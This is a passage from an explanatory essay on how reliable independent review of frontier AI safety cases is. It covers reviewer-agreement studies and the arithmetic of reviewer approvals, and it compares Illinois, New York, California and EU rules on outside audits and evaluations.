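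That comparison overstates the benefit of discussion for two reasons. The pairs had reread the papers with no time limit, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra reading. Each paper also had only four joint scores, compared with eight individual ones. The range of four scores is usually more than a quarter narrower than the range of eight, even if each score is no more reliable.

Two years later, the same team reported a larger experiment with contrary results in *Three Empirical Studies on the agreement of reviewers* (Kitchenham, Sjøberg and colleagues, 2012). They assigned 48 people to work alone, in pairs or in threes, and gave each person or team an hour to score one of two papers. Agreement was poor throughout, and the pairs and threes agreed with one another less than people working alone did.

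The hour may have been too short. Two of the eight three-person teams complained about it, and a team of three dropped out. The participants were also new to the checklist, which the first eight researchers had designed themselves. Some teams began talking almost at once, before their members had formed their own views. With only eight individuals and eight teams of each size, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, so it doesn't show that discussion is generally harmful, but it removes most of the support for assuming that discussion helps.

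Kitchenham and colleagues now recommend using three separate reviewers and taking the median of their scores on each question, with a discussion or a fourth reviewer only if the three strongly disagree. They prefer this partly because it takes less time. Three people working alone needed about 105 minutes in total, while a pair who discussed the paper needed about 110. The time saved matters less for safety cases, because DeepMind's reviewers each spent roughly 100 hours on their review, and an afternoon's meeting would have added little to that.

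The checklist made more difference than the discussion. When the first eight researchers worked alone, their totals over the nine questions had a reliability of 0.89, while a single overall mark had a reliability of 0.60. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take six people giving overall marks to match one person's total. Both figures probably overstate the reliability to expect in most uses, because one of the four papers was much weaker than the rest and easy to tell apart. The difference is still large enough that a checklist is worth trying before a company pays for a bigger panel.

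### Writing first and talking afterward

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors, but an early discussion can make their errors correlated. Suppose six reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.3, start by talking, and the first speaker sways the others so that half of each person's error variance is shared. Averaging can't reduce the shared half, so the panel's reliability is 30 / (30 + 35 + 35/6), or 0.42, which is lower than the 0.46 that two reviewers would reach by working separately.

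Discussion is still useful when someone can demonstrate the answer to a question. A reviewer who has found the crash in M's transcripts, for example, can settle the matter by showing the others the line. Kitchenham and colleagues cite research in which teams have a clearer advantage over individuals on such questions than on matters of judgement, where groups can drift toward extremes or press members to conform. Whether a company's executives would shut down a profitable model is a matter of judgement, and the most senior reviewer may have no better idea than the others.

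A panel can get most of the benefit of both methods by working in stages. Each reviewer first lists defeaters and scores the case alone. The panel then meets to discuss the defeaters, and each reviewer scores the case again in private. The company's board should see both sets of scores. If the scores move closer together, the second set is probably better when someone has produced new evidence. Otherwise, the first set is a more accurate record of how much the reviewers disagree.

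### What one approval tells a board

A board usually has to turn the panel's opinion into a decision to release the model or hold it back. Suppose that 30% of safety cases have a fatal flaw. A reviewer refuses 60% of the flawed cases and also wrongly refuses 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 300 are flawed and 700 are sound:

| The board requires | Flawed cases approved | Sound cases approved | Approved cases that are flawed |
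| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Approval from one reviewer | 120 | 560 | 18% |
| Approval from two independent reviewers | 48 | 448 | 10% |
| Approval from three independent reviewers | 19 | 358 | 5% |
| Approval from two reviewers who share all their errors | 120 | 560 | 18% |

An approval is twice as likely for a sound case (80%) as for a flawed one (40%), so each independent approval doubles the odds that the case is sound. The odds rise from 7 to 3 before review to 14 to 3 after one approval and 28 to 3 after two. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same errors as the first, the second approval is certain to follow the first, so the odds stay at 14 to 3.

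A board that requires three approvals is safer, but it rejects almost half of the sound cases. To get the share of approved cases that are flawed below 1%, it would need to require six approvals, and only 26% of the sound cases would pass. A majority vote rejects fewer sound cases. If the board accepts any case that at least two of three reviewers approve, it accepts 627 sound cases and 106 flawed ones. Compared with one reviewer, the number of sound cases rejected falls by almost half, from 140 to 73. But the number of flawed cases approved falls only from 120 to 106, and 14% of the approved cases are still flawed.

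These results depend on how many cases were flawed to begin with, which nobody knows for frontier AI. If 80% of cases are flawed, two-thirds of the cases that one reviewer approves are flawed too. Approval from an equally careful reviewer would be more reliable if fewer cases were flawed to begin with.

The 18% is the chance that an approved argument is flawed, not the chance that the model is dangerous.

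The value of an approval also depends on how bad the board considers each kind of mistake. Suppose that, in the board's view, releasing a model with a flawed safety case is five times as bad as holding back a model with a sound one. The board should then release the model only if the odds are better than 5 to 1 that the case is sound. After one approval, the odds are 4.7 to 1, so the board should hold the model back whether the reviewer approves the case or not, and the review is useful only if there is a second. After a second independent approval, the odds are 9.3 to 1 and the board should release the model.

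### Partly shared blind spots

Real reviewers will share some errors but not all. The two people who read the aircraft separation case had few findings in common, which suggests that a second reviewer can add a lot. But both hospital teams missed the most common problem.

Suppose that in a quarter of the flawed cases (75 out of 300), nobody on the panel can see the flaw, so reviewers treat those cases exactly as they treat sound ones. They are better at spotting the remaining flaws, so each reviewer still catches 60% overall. After two approvals, 12.5% of the approved cases are flawed, compared with 10% if the errors were fully independent. After three, about 11% are flawed. However many approvals the board requires, the share never falls below 9.7%, because reviewers approve the 75 cases with hidden flaws at the same rate as the 700 sound cases.

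After the second or third reviewer, a board will therefore gain more from adding someone with different knowledge or access than from another similar reviewer. If everyone on the panel has read only the developer's report, the next reviewer could examine the transcripts or interview the staff who ran the tests.

### What the rules require

As of the end of 2026, none of the three US state laws on frontier AI requires anyone outside the developer to judge whether the developer's safety argument is convincing. The European Union's code of practice calls for outside testing of the model.

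| Rules | Is an outside review compulsory? | What does the reviewer judge? | Who chooses and pays? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Compliance and internal controls | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Whatever the developer asks for | The developer, if it wants a review |
| California, SB 53 | No | Whatever the developer asks for | The developer, if it wants a review |
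| EU Code of Practice | Yes for companies that sign, with exemptions | The model | The developer appoints the evaluator, and presumably pays |

Illinois goes furthest of the three states. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, following it, and summarizing its risk assessments when it releases a model. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have enough authority.

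An auditor could confirm that M's developer published its framework, ran the 50 hacking tests it had promised and reported the results accurately. The developer would pass the audit, even though M's failure in all 50 tests does not show that it will never break into a network. If companies with flawed arguments pass such an audit as often as companies with sound ones, 30% of the cases that pass will be flawed, the same share as before the audit.

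The audit may still help whoever does review the argument. The company must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes under the law, along with anything else the audit reasonably needs. An auditor could check some of the kinds of facts that METR had to take on trust from Anthropic. But the public will see only a summary and a redacted report, and the company can redact the state's copy too.

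The Illinois law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit covers compliance with that ban. An auditor might therefore have to examine what supports a claim that the risk is "very low", which is closer to judging the argument itself. But the ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so an honest argument with a subtle flaw would probably pass.

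New York's original RAISE Act required a similar audit every year and barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment removed both provisions, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports.

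The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to send a new state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to share the office's running costs. The office must review reports of safety incidents. The reporting rules cover how it receives the risk summaries, protects them and passes them to other agencies, but do not require it to approve or reject them.

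The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes similar reporting duties, and developers send the summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It sets no particular standard for what developers disclose, as the California State Assembly pointed out in an analysis. In both states, a large developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but it can lawfully report that none were involved if that is true.

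### Outside evaluation in Europe

Companies that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* must have independent external evaluators test their most advanced models. Testing a model demands more than checking compliance, but a reassuring test result is only one part of a safety case. DeepMind's reviewers accepted that Gemini had done badly on most of the tests but still objected to the conclusions DeepMind drew from them.

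Signing the Code of Practice is optional. Developers can show in other ways that they meet the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It could use these powers to examine a developer's reasoning, but they don't require it to judge every safety case before release.

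The code exempts a company from outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code. Comparable benchmark results are part of the test for similar safety. The second exemption in effect reuses the earlier approval, so if the first model's evaluators overlooked a danger that both models have, both will be treated as compliant on the basis of one mistaken evaluation.

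### Letting the developer choose

Illinois has some protection against friendly auditors. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor, and the audit rules do not stop it from switching to a more lenient one the next year.

If a developer can choose which reviews to publish, an approval can be worth little even when every reviewer is honest. Suppose a developer shows its safety case privately to three independent reviewers, each as accurate as those in the table, and publishes only the approvals. A flawed case has a 78% chance of winning at least one approval (1 − 0.6³), and a sound case has a 99% chance. About 25% of the cases with a published approval would then be flawed, compared with 18% if the developer could use only one reviewer and 30% with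 no review.

A regulator could prevent this by assigning the reviewers itself and charging the developer for them. A less demanding rule would require the developer to announce each review before it begins, as METR did with Anthropic's permission for the Opus 4.6 report. The board and the public could then count the announced reviews that were never published.
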